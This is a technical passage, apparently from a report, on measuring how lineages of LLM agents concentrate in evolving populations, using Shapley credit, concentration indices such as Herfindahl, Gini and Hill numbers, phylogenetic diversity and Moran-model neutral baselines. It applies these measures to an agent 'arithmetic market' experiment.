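The shares become more extreme as the net gain approaches zero. If the last contribution is −13 instead of −4, the net gain is 1 and the shares are 1,200%, 200% and −1,300%, even though the two improving lineages contributed the same amounts as before. If the last contribution is −15, the net change is −1, so the two improving lineages have negative shares and the declining one has a share of 1,500%.

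It's better to report the contributions in points and add up the gains and losses separately. In the original example, the gross gain is 14 points, of which the first lineage produced 86% and the second 14%. The gross loss is 4 points, all from the third. The shares of gross gain are never negative and add up to 100%, so a concentration index can use them. The net figure should appear beside them, because a population can have a large gross gain without improving overall.

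Gross figures can overstate gains because scores vary from one test to the next. Even if no lineage changed, some would appear to gain and others to lose, and adding up only the gains would give a positive total. Repeating each evaluation several times shows roughly how much scores vary by chance, and a gain no larger than that shouldn't count for much.

### Credit by removal

If a developer can send each task to whichever agent handles it best, the relevant measure is *population coverage*, the fraction of tasks solved by at least one agent, rather than the average. A weak lineage that solves a few unusual tasks may then be more valuable than a strong one that duplicates the others. The obvious way to credit a lineage is to count the tasks that only its agents solve.

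Gains are hard to credit to individual lineages when several lineages solve the same tasks. Suppose lineages A, B and C solve 58 tasks between them. A and B both solve 30 that C does not, all three solve 12, only A solves 10 and only C solves 6.

| Lineage | Tasks solved | Tasks lost if deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 10 | 29 |
| B | 42 | 0 | 19 |
| C | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 112 | 16 | 58 |

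The removal losses add up to 16 of the 58 tasks. B solves 42 tasks but gets no credit, because A also solves all of them. Yet deleting A and B together would lose 40 tasks, four times the sum of their separate losses. Deleting whole lineages accounts for overlap within a lineage but not between lineages. Deleting single agents would be even less informative, because a deleted agent's close relatives usually solve the same tasks.

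Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, faced this problem when assessing programs that solve logic puzzles. Crediting each program with what is lost when it is removed penalises programs that resemble one another, so they proposed using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. Suppose the lineages join the population one at a time, and each is credited with the tasks it adds on arrival. A lineage's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of arrival. B adds 42 tasks in each of the two orders where it comes first, 30 in the one where only C is ahead of it, and none in the three where A is ahead of it, so its Shapley value is 114/6, or 19. Shapley values always add up to the total, which here is 58 tasks.

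Removal and Shapley values can rank the same candidates very differently. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compares algorithms for a route-planning puzzle. CS2SA performed worst on its own and had the lowest Shapley value, but removing it would have hurt the full set most. S5 performed best on its own and had the highest Shapley value, but came third on removal. Removal shows how much the present set depends on an algorithm, while the Shapley value is a better guide to how much the algorithm contributes in general, including to smaller sets. The Shapley value can still favour an entrant that does poorly by ordinary standards. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) found this for a solver called Yuck, which ranked low in a 2021 competition but contributed a lot to the combined set.

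The main difficulty is computation, since 20 lineages have over a million possible subsets. If the score is a plain count of covered tasks, analysts can instead divide the credit for each task equally among the lineages that solve it. In the example, A gets half of 30, a third of 12 and all of 10, which makes 29. This shortcut fails if agents work together or learn from one another, because then the score of a subset isn't known until someone runs it. Analysts usually use only a random sample of the possible orders. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) tests a more elaborate sampling method, which was much more accurate than simple random sampling in some settings and did poorly in others.

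By the end of a run, several lineages may also solve a task that only one could solve at first, and the first lineage then gets the same credit as those that solved it later. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, found that the Shapley value unfairly penalises older algorithms that advanced the field and were later outperformed. Newer programs are often improved versions of older ones (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021), so Kotthoff and colleagues' "temporal" Shapley value takes into account when each algorithm appeared. In an agent population, all the founders are present from the start, so the useful date is when each lineage first solved each task.

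For the same reason, subtracting a lineage's old Shapley value from its new one is a bad measure of its gain. If lineage A is the only one that can solve a task at the start and lineage B later learns to solve it, A's credit for that task drops from 1 to ½, even though A's ability hasn't changed. It is better to divide credit only for the tasks that no lineage could solve at the start.

This analysis removes B only from the recorded results. If B had been absent from the beginning, other agents would have taken its places in the population, and they might have learned to solve the same tasks or different ones. Finding out requires rerunning the whole process several times without B, since any two runs will differ by chance.

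### Credit for descendants' success

An agent can also matter because of what its descendants become, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which coding agent to modify next on this basis. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call an agent and all its descendants a *clade*. A clade is a lineage that can start from any agent in the tree, not just a founder.

Their measure, *clade metaproductivity* (CMP), is a forecast of how good the chosen agent from a clade will be when the run ends:

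CMP(T, a) = E[U(a\*)], where a\* is the agent in C(T_B, a) with the highest Score

Here T is the current tree of agents, and a is the agent the system is about to modify. T_B is the tree when the budget runs out, and C(T_B, a) is a's clade in that final tree. Score is the rule the system uses to pick its final agent, and U is that agent's true success rate over all the tasks. E is the average over the ways the run might continue under the system's rules for choosing and testing agents. If the system could pick the best agent without error, CMP would be the expected success rate of the best agent in the clade. Wang and colleagues also define a global version, in which the system picks the final agent from the whole tree, so the measure includes an agent's effect on the rest of the search.

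Nobody can observe CMP during a run, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade ÷ all tests taken by the clade

Suppose an agent has passed 4 of 10 tests, one of its children has passed 12 of 20, and the other has passed 1 of 10. The estimate is 17/40, or 42.5%. A plain average of the three success rates would be 37%. The estimate is higher because the better child has taken more tests. The system deliberately gives more tests to agents that have done well, which pulls the estimate towards the best members of the clade. But the estimate is still an average, so it can be low even when the clade contains an excellent agent. If nine descendants pass 30% of their tests, one passes 70%, and all take the same number, the estimate for those ten is 34%.

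To check such estimates after a run, Wang and colleagues use an *empirical CMP*, the highest success rate observed in the clade, excluding the original agent. Including it would let its own score help predict itself. In the example, the empirical CMP is 60%, from the better child. Two earlier systems used measures based on agents' own scores, which correlated only weakly with empirical CMP. This is plausible because an agent can be good at the test but bad at rewriting its own code, or the reverse.

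CMP was designed to guide a search, and it needs some changes before it can measure credit. It measures performance rather than improvement, so a founder that scores 60% and has descendants no better than itself still gets a high value. Subtracting the founder's own score from the empirical CMP fixes that. The values also can't be added up, because one excellent agent raises the CMP of all its ancestors. Finally, a clade's result depends on how often the system modified its members, because a clade with more descendants has more chances to produce a high score. An agent that the system never modified has no empirical CMP.

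Harris instead measures a lineage's long-term success by how fast it grows. In his model, an AI's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. The *lineage exponent* is the geometric mean, over infinitely many generations, of the average fitness of an AI's descendants in each generation. The mean is geometric because growth multiplies across generations. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 4 and 1, it grows fourfold every two generations, the same as at a steady rate of 2. A lineage with a constant fitness of 2.2 will eventually overtake it, even though the ordinary average of 4 and 1 is 2.5. The lineage exponent therefore predicts which lineages will dominate the population, while CMP predicts which will contain the best agent. A lineage could have a high lineage exponent but a low CMP if, for example, people allocate computing power to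 agents that seem impressive but solve few tasks.

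## Turning lineage shares into a concentration index

Lineage shares and gain shares are both lists with one number per founder. Condensing a list into a concentration index lets an analyst compare runs or follow one run over time. Several indices are in common use, and they can rank the same two populations in opposite orders.

A made-up case shows how they differ. Two populations each began with ten founders and now have 100 agents. In the first, one lineage has 50 agents, five have 10 each, and the other four have died out. In the second, only two lineages survive, with 50 agents each. In the formulas below, p is one lineage's share, n is the number of lineages, and Σ means a sum over all lineages.

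### The largest lineages

The *top-k share* is the sum of the k largest shares. In the six-lineage population it is 50% for k = 1 and 70% for k = 3. The measure is easy to explain, but it ignores how the rest of the population divides. The top-1 share is also 50% in the two-lineage population, where four more lineages have died out. The top-2 share is 60% in the six-lineage population and 100% in the two-lineage one. Because the result depends so much on k, the analyst should choose k before seeing the results.

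The *Nakamoto coefficient* is the smallest number of holders that together have more than half of the total. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization* to judge how decentralised systems such as Bitcoin are. It is 2 for both populations here because the largest lineage in each has exactly half. If either of those lineages gained a single agent, its population's coefficient would drop to 1, so small changes near the threshold can look important.

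### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the effective number

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index uses every share:

H = Σ p²

For the six-lineage population, the index is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. Economists often use percentages instead of fractions, which would give 3,000. With fractions, the index is 1 when one lineage holds the whole share and 1/n when all n lineages have equal shares.

H is also the probability that two agents picked at random belong to the same lineage, if the same agent can be picked twice. When H is 0.30, a developer who asks one random agent for an answer and another to check it will get two agents from the same lineage about three times in ten. In very small populations, H noticeably overstates the chance that two different agents share a lineage. For example, if a population had ten agents, with five in one lineage and one in each of five others, H would still be 0.30,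 but two different agents would share a lineage only 22% of the time.

The *effective number of lineages* is the number of equally large lineages that would give the same index. Since n equal lineages have an index of 1/n, the effective number is 1/H. It is 3.3 for the six-lineage population and 2 for the other one. Because shares are squared, large lineages contribute most of the index. In the six-lineage population, the 50% lineage contributes 0.25 of the 0.30. If the top share is 50%, the effective number is therefore between 2, when one other lineage holds the rest, and just under 4, when the rest is split among many tiny lineages.

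It's best to show the value for each run, because an average over runs depends on whether you average the index or its inverse, the effective number of lineages. Suppose one run ends in a takeover by a single lineage and another ends with ten equal lineages. Their effective numbers are 1 and 10, which average 5.5. Their indices are 1 and 0.1, which average 0.55, which corresponds to an effective number of only 1.8.

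### Entropy and Hill numbers

*Shannon entropy* measures how uncertain an observer would be about the lineage of a randomly chosen agent:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, and extinct lineages count as zero. The six-lineage population has an entropy of 1.50, and the two-lineage population has an entropy of 0.69. These values are hard to interpret, but raising e to the power of each one converts them into effective numbers of lineages, 4.5 and 2.

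The two effective numbers for the six-lineage population, 3.3 and 4.5, differ because entropy gives small lineages more weight. Both belong to a family called *Hill numbers*:

Dₐ = (Σ pᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

The "order" *a* controls how much weight the large lineages get. Order 0 counts the surviving lineages. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its result approaches the entropy version as *a* approaches 1. Order 2 gives 1/H, and as *a* goes to infinity the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. For the six-lineage population, these four values are 6, 4.5, 3.3 and 2. For two equal lineages, every order gives 2. A steep fall from order 0 to order 2 suggests that most of the surviving lineages are small.

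Hill numbers are also easy to compare. Suppose a developer pools two populations, each with the same six-lineage pattern but with no founders in common. All the Hill numbers double, as one would expect, while entropy rises only from 1.50 to 2.19.

The family also lets us bound the effective number, 1/H, when a paper doesn't report every lineage's share. For the arithmetic market, Pilgrim and colleagues give the average number of surviving founders and the average leading share, which correspond to the two ends of the family. The average 1/H must lie between the average number of surviving founders and the inverse of the average leading share. That puts it between 3.1 and 6.7 in the neutral version, 2.1 and 5.1 in the accuracy market, and 1.1 and 1.3 in the token market. The first two ranges overlap, so these averages don't show whether the neutral version or the accuracy market ended with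 more concentrated lineages.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

To draw a *Lorenz curve*, a tool from the study of income inequality, the analyst ranks the lineages from smallest to largest and plots the cumulative share of the population they hold. In the six-lineage population, the smallest 40% of lineages hold no agents, the smallest 50% hold a tenth of them, and the smallest 90% hold half. If all the lineages were the same size, the curve would be a straight diagonal.

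The *Gini coefficient* is the area between the diagonal and the curve, as a fraction of the whole area under the diagonal. An equivalent formula compares every lineage with every other:

G = ΣΣ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here μ is the average share, or 1/n. G is 0 when all lineages have equal shares. For the six-lineage population, the area under the curve is 0.20 and the area under the diagonal is 0.50, so G = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

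That figure includes the four extinct lineages. Without them, it falls to 0.33. In the two-lineage population, the Gini is 0.80 with the extinct lineages and 0 without them, because the two survivors have exactly equal shares. Excluding extinct lineages therefore changes which population ranks as more unequal. After a takeover, only one lineage is left, so the survivors-only Gini is always 0 and can't be used to detect takeovers.

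Including the extinct lineages causes a different problem, because the Gini coefficient then depends on the number of founders. If the six-lineage population had started with 100 founders and 94 of their lineages had died out, its Gini would be 0.96. Its Herfindahl index would still be 0.30, because extinct lineages add nothing to that sum.

Ray (2021) points out in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)”* that analysts also use two versions of the formula, one dividing by n² and the other by n(n − 1). The two versions always rank two distributions the same way if n is the same, but may rank them differently if it isn't. With so few lineages, the choice also changes the values noticeably. The six-lineage population's 0.60 becomes 0.67 under the second version. If one of ten founding lineages takes over, the first version gives 0.90, and if one of two takes over, it gives 0.50. The second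 version gives 1 in both cases.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raises a more basic objection in *Against overuse of the Gini coefficient* (2021). He argues that the index combines two different problems, people having too little and a few people having too much power. He imagines one society in which half the people share everything equally and the rest have nothing, and another in which one person owns half of everything and the others share the remainder equally.

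In one population of 100 lineages, 50 have died out and the other 50 hold 2% each. In another, all 100 survive, but one holds half the population and the others hold about 0.5% each. The Gini coefficients are nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, while the effective numbers of lineages are 50 and 4.0, so the Gini coefficient doesn't reflect a large difference in concentration.

Buterin adds that the Gini is especially misleading for online communities, because many people join casually and hold very little. Someone with $15 in cryptocurrency may have opened a wallet for fun. An agent population can have a similar problem if a developer starts with many hasty prompts and expects most of them to fail immediately. Their extinction raises the Gini without showing much about competition among the serious candidates. Buterin recommends starting with the Herfindahl index, which small holders barely affect.

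A related criticism is that the Gini understates inequality when a few values are extremely large. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) notes that a Pareto distribution with infinite variance can have a Gini of 0.5, the same as any exponential distribution. It proposes a different index, the variance divided by the average of the squared values. For lineage shares, this equals 1 − (effective number ÷ n), which gives 0.50 and 0.96 for the two 100-lineage patterns. The index separates them well, but like the Gini, it changes with the number of founders.

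### Which index to use

The choice of index depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Question | Index | Six-lineage population | Two-lineage population |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many founders still have descendants? | Hill number of order 0 | 6 | 2 |
| How much of the population does the leader hold? | Top-1 share | 50% | 50% |
| How often do two random agents share a founder? | Herfindahl index | 0.30 | 0.50 |
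| How many equal lineages would be as concentrated? | Effective number, 1/H | 3.3 | 2 |
| What is the effective number if small lineages get more weight? | Exponential of entropy | 4.5 | 2 |
| How unequally did the founders fare? | Gini, extinct lineages included | 0.60 | 0.80 |

For most purposes, the effective number 1/H is the best single figure, but the top-1 share and the number of surviving founders are also worth reporting. All three depend on where the analyst cuts the tree and are hard to interpret without a neutral baseline.

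The same indices work for gain shares. In the earlier example, lineages A, B and C had 60%, 20% and 20% of the agents, and 10%, 0% and 90% of the gains. The effective number of lineages is 2.3 for the agents but only 1.2 for the gains, so the gains were more concentrated than the population. If some lineages got worse, the indices work only with shares of the gross gain. The earlier net shares of 120%, 20% and −40% would give an effective number of 0.6, which is meaningless because it is less than one lineage.

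### When separate lineages are close cousins

Buterin ends by noting a limit of all these indices. The harm from concentration depends on the holders' sizes, but also on how they are related and whether they can collude. Agents in different lineages may be closely related if their founders were near-copies of one another, so a population can have many lineages of equal size and still have very little variety in its ancestry.

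Three measures use the shape of the family tree to detect this. The *time to the most recent common ancestor* is how far back all living agents last shared an ancestor. *Mean pairwise distance* is the average number of steps along the tree between two living agents. *Evolutionary distinctiveness* gives each agent a score, which is high if the agent has few close relatives.

To calculate distinctiveness, the analyst divides the length of each branch equally among the living agents that descend from it. An agent's score is the sum of its portions along the path from the root of the tree:

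distinctiveness of agent x = Σ (branch length ÷ number of living agents descended from that branch)

The scores of all the living agents add up to the total branch length of their tree, which biologists call *phylogenetic diversity*. *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (Wicke and Mooers, 2026) reviews this family of measures and reports a proof that an agent's distinctiveness equals its Shapley value when phylogenetic diversity is the total to be divided. The living descendants of a branch split the credit for it equally, as lineages do when several solve the same task.

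In each of three made-up populations, four agents of the previous generation have two living children each. Counting those four as founders gives four equal lineages and an effective number of 4. The populations differ only in their earlier history. In the first, the four founders are siblings. In the second, their lines separated ten generations ago. In the third, three founders are siblings and the fourth's line separated from theirs ten generations ago.

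| | Four siblings | Four old lines | Three siblings, one old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of lineages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Generations back to the common ancestor | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 3.7 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The time to the common ancestor is the same for the second and third populations, because a single old line is enough to lengthen it. It shows when the last complete takeover began, but not how closely related most agents are. Mean pairwise distance and mean distinctiveness both place the third population between the other two. In that population, the two agents from the old line score 5.5 for distinctiveness and the other six score 2.8, so the individual scores also show which agents would be the greatest loss.

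A developer with limited storage can use phylogenetic diversity to decide which agents to keep. Wicke and Mooers note that repeatedly adding the agent that contributes the most new branch length always finds the best set of a given size. This method no longer works if some agents need more storage than others. They also warn that removing certain species can completely reverse the distinctiveness ranking of the rest, so the scores need recalculating after deletions.

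More ancestral variety doesn't guarantee more varied abilities. Wicke and Mooers stress that phylogenetic diversity matches feature diversity only under specific conditions. Two lines of agents can be separate for 50 generations and still have almost identical prompts. An analyst could measure branches by the amount of change instead of by generations, but that amount is usually estimated. Frohn and Manson (2025), in *On properties driving diversity index selection*, examine how to choose an index whose scoring of species holds when branch lengths are uncertain.

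It's also hard to infer from these measures why a population became concentrated. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* compares simulated populations of 32,768 agents, with 50 runs per condition. In the baseline condition, each parent is the better of two randomly chosen agents. Mean pairwise distance, counted in branching points, fell when each parent was the best of four, but it also fell when parents were chosen entirely at random. An index of how lopsided the tree is also fell in both cases, though one might expect it to rise when one lineage dominates.

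Mean distinctiveness was more informative, since it fell under stronger selection and rose under random choice. But it also rose when the simulation divided the population among 1,024 "islands" with little migration between them. A developer who spreads agents over many machines could see the same rise without any change in selection.

In a second system, several effects reversed direction when the tree recorded distinct genotypes instead of individuals. The same study concludes that comparing trees from populations of different sizes or ages will require better ways to normalise the measures. Until these exist, the safest comparisons are between populations of the same size, after the same number of generations, with trees that record the same unit.

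### Does ancestral diversity predict success?

In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether tree-based diversity predicts a run's success better than trait-based diversity, the variety of behaviours in the population. They combined five problems with five ways of choosing parents:

- *Tournament* selection takes the best of a small random group.
- *Random* selection ignores performance.
- *Fitness sharing* also holds tournaments, but lowers the scores of agents that resemble many others.
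- *Lexicase* selection goes through the test cases in random order and keeps only the best performers on each, until one agent is left or the cases run out.
- *Eco-EA* links each subtask to a limited resource, so a subtask earns less when many agents perform it.

The main problem was an "exploration diagnostic". Each agent is a list of 50 numbers between 0 and 25. Its score starts at the highest number in the list and adds the numbers after it as long as they keep falling. A list whose highest number comes late can improve quickly at first, but has too few numbers left to reach a high total. A population does better if it maintains several starting positions. Hernandez and colleagues ran each selection method 50 times with 500 agents for 500,000 generations. The other four problems were counting odd numbers, performing logic operations, sorting, and a standard artificial problem called an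 NK landscape. Runs on these four used 1,000 agents for 1,000 generations.

The study found no consistent correlation between the number of distinct behaviours and the mean pairwise distance, and in some cases the correlation was negative. The two measures disagreed strongly under tournament selection. *Chapter 2 Exploration Diagnostic*, the study's online supplement, reports that the tournament populations ended with more distinct behaviours than the random ones. Yet no two living types were ever more than two steps apart on the tree, so they were siblings at most, and many were probably one mutation away from a common parent. These populations looked diverse when types were counted, but they were among the least diverse by ancestry.

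The link between tree-based diversity and success is less clear. On the exploration test, selection methods that kept more of this diversity tended to reach better scores, apart from random selection. But among runs that used the same method, diversity and score were not consistently correlated. With Eco-EA the correlation was negative, because diversity collapsed when the descendants of a good solution spread through the population. An early trial had shown a strong positive correlation for lexicase selection, but it disappeared when Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment.

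Because success can itself destroy diversity, they used *transfer entropy*, which measures how much past diversity improves a prediction of present fitness beyond what past fitness already provides. They calculated it over gaps of 10 to 100,000 generations. On the exploration test, tree-based diversity predicted fitness substantially better than trait-based diversity did under fitness sharing, lexicase selection and Eco-EA, even tens of thousands of generations ahead. On the other four problems, both kinds of diversity predicted much less, but tree-based diversity still did better where there was a visible difference.

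Hernandez and colleagues call this strong evidence that tree-based diversity is the better predictor in general, which seems too strong given how much weaker the results were on four of the five problems. The supplementary figures also raise a doubt about the main test. In the comparison of maximum pairwise distance (tree-based) with the number of behaviours (trait-based), trait-based diversity does better under tournament selection for gaps of up to 10,000 generations. Tree-based diversity has its largest advantage under random selection, where fitness doesn't affect who reproduces and so there is no search for diversity to help. Part of that advantage may therefore come from how the calculation treats the two measures.

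Later work has mostly built on this result. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) states that runs with more phylogenetic diversity are more likely to produce a good solution "in many contexts", and investigates using ancestry to choose better parents during a run. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* cites two further studies, from 2022 and 2023, that used tree measures to predict which runs would succeed. The 2021 experiments evolved lists of numbers, strings of bits, sorting networks and short programs for at least 1,000 generations. Populations of language-model agents may run for only a few dozen generations, as the arithmetic market did, leaving much less time for deep branches to form.

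## Telling selection from chance

Drift alone can produce a high concentration index, so the index doesn't show why a population became concentrated. To test for selection, an analyst has to compare the index with the neutral baseline, which is the value expected from drift alone. A short formula gives this baseline for simple populations, and simulation gives it for the rest.

### The Moran model

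The simplest model of drift is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The population always has N agents. At each step, one agent leaves and a copy of an agent takes its place. Both agents are chosen at random, regardless of merit. The same agent can be chosen for both roles, in which case nothing changes.

Drift in this model always ends with one lineage taking over. While two or more lineages remain, there is some chance, however small, that the next steps all favour the same lineage until it fills the population, so this eventually happens. The takeover is permanent because a lineage that has died out can't return. The same is true of any finite population with random copying, unless new founders keep arriving from outside. Each of the N founders has a 1/N chance of taking over, and a lineage that has grown to 30% of the population has a 30% chance from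 that point.

It's easier to work out how long this takes by tracing the N living agents' lines of ancestors back in time. At each birth, the child's line joins its parent's. Lines never split, and the number left at the start of tracking is the number of founders with living descendants.

When n lines remain, going back one more replacement merges two of them only if the newborn agent is on one line (probability n/N) and its parent is on another (probability (n − 1)/N). The probability of a merger is therefore n(n − 1)/N² per replacement. *A master equation approach to the n−coalescent problem* (Houchmandzadeh, 2025) uses this rate to derive the full probability distribution of the number of ancestors at any time.

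When n lines remain in a population of N agents, the average wait for the next merger is N²/(n(n − 1)) replacements. Adding up the waits from N lines down to one gives N(N − 1), which is 380 replacements for 20 agents, enough to renew the whole population 19 times. Most founders' lineages die out quickly, but the last two coexist for an average of 200 replacements, more than half of the total.

### How many founders should survive

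Biologists usually measure time in units chosen so that any two lines merge at an average rate of once per unit. In the Moran model, a replacement merges a given pair with probability 2/N², so one unit is N²/2 replacements, or 200 for a population of 20. With n lines there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so n falls by about n(n − 1)/2 per unit of time. Solving that equation gives

1/n(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)e^(−t/2)

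where n(t) is the approximate number of surviving founders and t is the number of replacements divided by N²/2. Jewett and Rosenberg (2014), in *Theory and applications of a deterministic approximation to the coalescent model*, show that this formula approaches the true average for both very short and very long times. In between, it is slightly too high, because it ignores variation between runs. Runs with more lines than average lose them disproportionately fast.

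Similar reasoning gives a baseline for the Herfindahl index. Two different agents still belong to different lineages after s replacements with probability (1 − 2/N²)^s, so

expected H = 1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N²)^s

For a population of 20 under drift alone, the results are:

| Replacements | Surviving founders, formula | Surviving founders, exact average | Expected Herfindahl index | Chance of takeover |
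|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 0.14 | under 0.1% |
| 48 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 18% |
| 380 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.86 | 61% |

A single run can differ a good deal from these averages. *Recovering Population Parameters from a Single Gene Genealogy*, by Maruvka, Shnerb and colleagues, shows that the number of ancestral lines is nearly deterministic in large samples, but it varies more in a population of 20. After 48 replacements, the number of surviving founders has a standard deviation of about 1.25, so most runs would end with between four and eight.

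The baseline also depends on how replacement works. If a developer replaces the whole population at once and each new agent gets a random parent, one unit of time is N generations, or N² births. That is twice as many births as in the Moran model, so the same number of births causes about half as much drift.

Replacing many agents at once also allows several lines to merge in the same step, which the formula ignores. Bhaskar, Clark and Song (2013), in *Distortion of genealogical properties when the sample is very large*, found that lines then disappear faster than the formula's underlying pairwise model predicts if the sample is nearly as large as the population. A complete ancestry log meets this condition because it includes every agent. After one full replacement of 20 agents, an average of 12.8 founders have descendants, while the pairwise model predicts 13.6.

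An archive that never deletes agents needs a different baseline. If every agent is equally likely to be the next parent, lineages that get ahead early tend to stay ahead, but no lineage dies out. With 20 founders, the leading share eventually averages about 18% and the Herfindahl index about 0.10, so a leading share of 18% is not evidence of selection.

### The arithmetic market against its baseline

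In the neutral version of the arithmetic market, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two random agents each round and chose parents at random, so its results can be used to check the formula against real language-model agents. The table gives averages over ten 25-round runs of each version.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements per run before the final round | 18.6 | 48.5 | 48 |
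| Surviving founders (standard deviation) | 5.1 (1.7) | 1.3 (0.7) | 6.7 (0.9) |
| Leading lineage's share | 47% | 93% | 32% |
| Accuracy, first to final round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to final round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |

The most concentrated population, in the token market, was also the one that lost capability.

In the neutral version, two agents left after each of the first 24 rounds, making 48 replacements. The Moran model predicts 6.2 surviving founders, and the observed average was 6.7. The average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.4, so a gap of 0.5 is unremarkable. But Pilgrim and colleagues don't specify whether an agent that had just left could still be a parent. If it couldn't, the prediction falls to about 5.8 and the gap grows to a little over two standard errors, which is mildly surprising. Either way,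 drift accounts for the loss of most founders in this version.

Drift can't account for the token market. With almost the same number of replacements, drift would produce a takeover in fewer than one run in a thousand, but takeover occurred in eight of the ten runs. (An average of 1.3 founders means the other two runs ended with two and three.) Fisher's exact test, comparing these eight takeovers with none in ten neutral runs, gives a p-value of about 0.0007, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if takeover were equally likely in both versions.

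### Matching the turnover

The accuracy market appears to have a modest effect in the published figures, with 5.1 surviving founders against 6.7. Pilgrim and colleagues report twelve significance tests, all on accuracy or token use, so none covers this difference. A rough calculation from the standard deviations gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.9 founders around the difference of 1.6.

But the neutral version is the wrong baseline here, because it replaced two agents a round while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. After the accuracy market's roughly 19 replacements, drift alone would leave 10 or 11 founding lineages. The accuracy market kept about five fewer, so the published comparison greatly understates its concentration. The 95% interval for its average number of surviving founders, roughly 3.9 to 6.3, is far below the number expected from drift.

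The raw counts show the same pattern. Across the ten runs of the accuracy market, 186 replacements eliminated 149 of the 200 founding lineages. In the neutral version, 480 replacements eliminated 133. Each replacement removes one agent, so it can end at most one lineage, and in the accuracy market four out of five did.

The leading lineage's share was also larger than expected under drift. It was 47%, whereas drift with 19 replacements would give an average of at most 37%, because a leader's share can't exceed the square root of the Herfindahl index.

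The market's rules create some concentration themselves, so better prompts may not explain all of this excess. Only the five most profitable survivors can become parents, so lineages without an agent in the top five can shrink but not grow. The ranking uses each agent's average profit per round over its whole life, so a few lucky answers can keep an agent in the top five for several rounds.

The starting balance also protects newcomers from early removal. Agents start with 1,000 units and lose a net 400 for each wrong answer, so none can go bankrupt before its third answer. At the initial accuracy of 37%, a typical agent lost about 215 units a round and ran out of money in the fifth round. The first wave of bankruptcies therefore removed founders, many of them childless, while newcomers were still protected. Random removal would have hit newcomers as often as founders and ended fewer founding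 lineages.

A stricter baseline would keep all these rules and remove only the differences between prompts. In each round, the analyst would give every simulated agent the same chance of answering correctly, equal to the population's real accuracy in that round, and then apply the usual payments, bankruptcies and choice of parents. If the real runs were still more concentrated than the simulated ones after the same number of replacements, differences between prompts would be the likely reason. The experiment's code and data are public, so anyone could do this without running a language model again.

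### Lucky founders

Even when concentration clearly exceeds the baseline, the winning founder need not have been the best one. Suppose one founder's descendants are r times as likely as other agents to become parents. In the Moran model, the chance that this lineage takes over is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

In a population of 20, the lineage of a founder with a 10% advantage (r = 1.1) takes over 10.7% of the time, compared with 5% under drift alone. Even a founder whose descendants are twice as likely to be parents has only a 50% chance of its lineage taking over, because the lineage can easily die out while it is still small.

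Chance matters less when a trait is already common and the population is large. Tanaka (2026) studied this in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, using groups of GPT-4o agents that had to agree on a name for an object. In each exchange, one random agent proposed a name and another added the exchange to its record of past conversations. There was no reward and no right answer. In groups of 24 with three possible names, the agents converged on one name, but the name varied between runs.

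When agents could choose between the names "Dog" and "Cat", the winning name varied between runs in groups of eight, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Tanaka attributes this to a weak bias that decides the outcome in large groups but is outweighed by random sampling in small ones. These agents learned from one another rather than descending from one another, but the same effect appears in the Moran model. If half the population starts with a trait that makes agents 1% more likely to become parents, the trait takes over in 51% of runs with eight agents and 98% of runs with 800.

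Even in a large population, however, a good founder that starts out alone nearly always dies out. With the same 1% advantage, a single founder among 800 takes over only about 1% of the time, which is eight times its chance under drift.

The best way to identify a good founder is to save the founders and start every run with the same set. If merit makes no difference, each of 20 founders has a 5% chance of finishing with the largest lineage in a given run. The chance that any founder does so in at least four of ten runs is then at most about 2%. The arithmetic market can't provide this evidence, because each run began with 20 newly written prompts. A check that takes less compute is to test the winning and losing founders again on new tasks. If the winner was lucky, its advantage should disappear.

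### Traits that spread for other reasons

When a lineage spreads, everything in its prompt spreads with it. Suppose a winning founder's prompt instructs the model to skip its working and to address the user formally. Only the first instruction saves tokens, but both may end up in every agent. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*. An analyst who sees formal language throughout the final population could easily mistake it for a trait the market favoured.

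An analyst can detect a hitchhiking trait in two ways. The first is to compare independent runs, where a hitchhiking trait will usually vary with the founder that happens to win, while a trait that selection favours should recur. The second is to delete the instruction that produces the trait from some prompts, add it to others and see whether the agents' earnings change.

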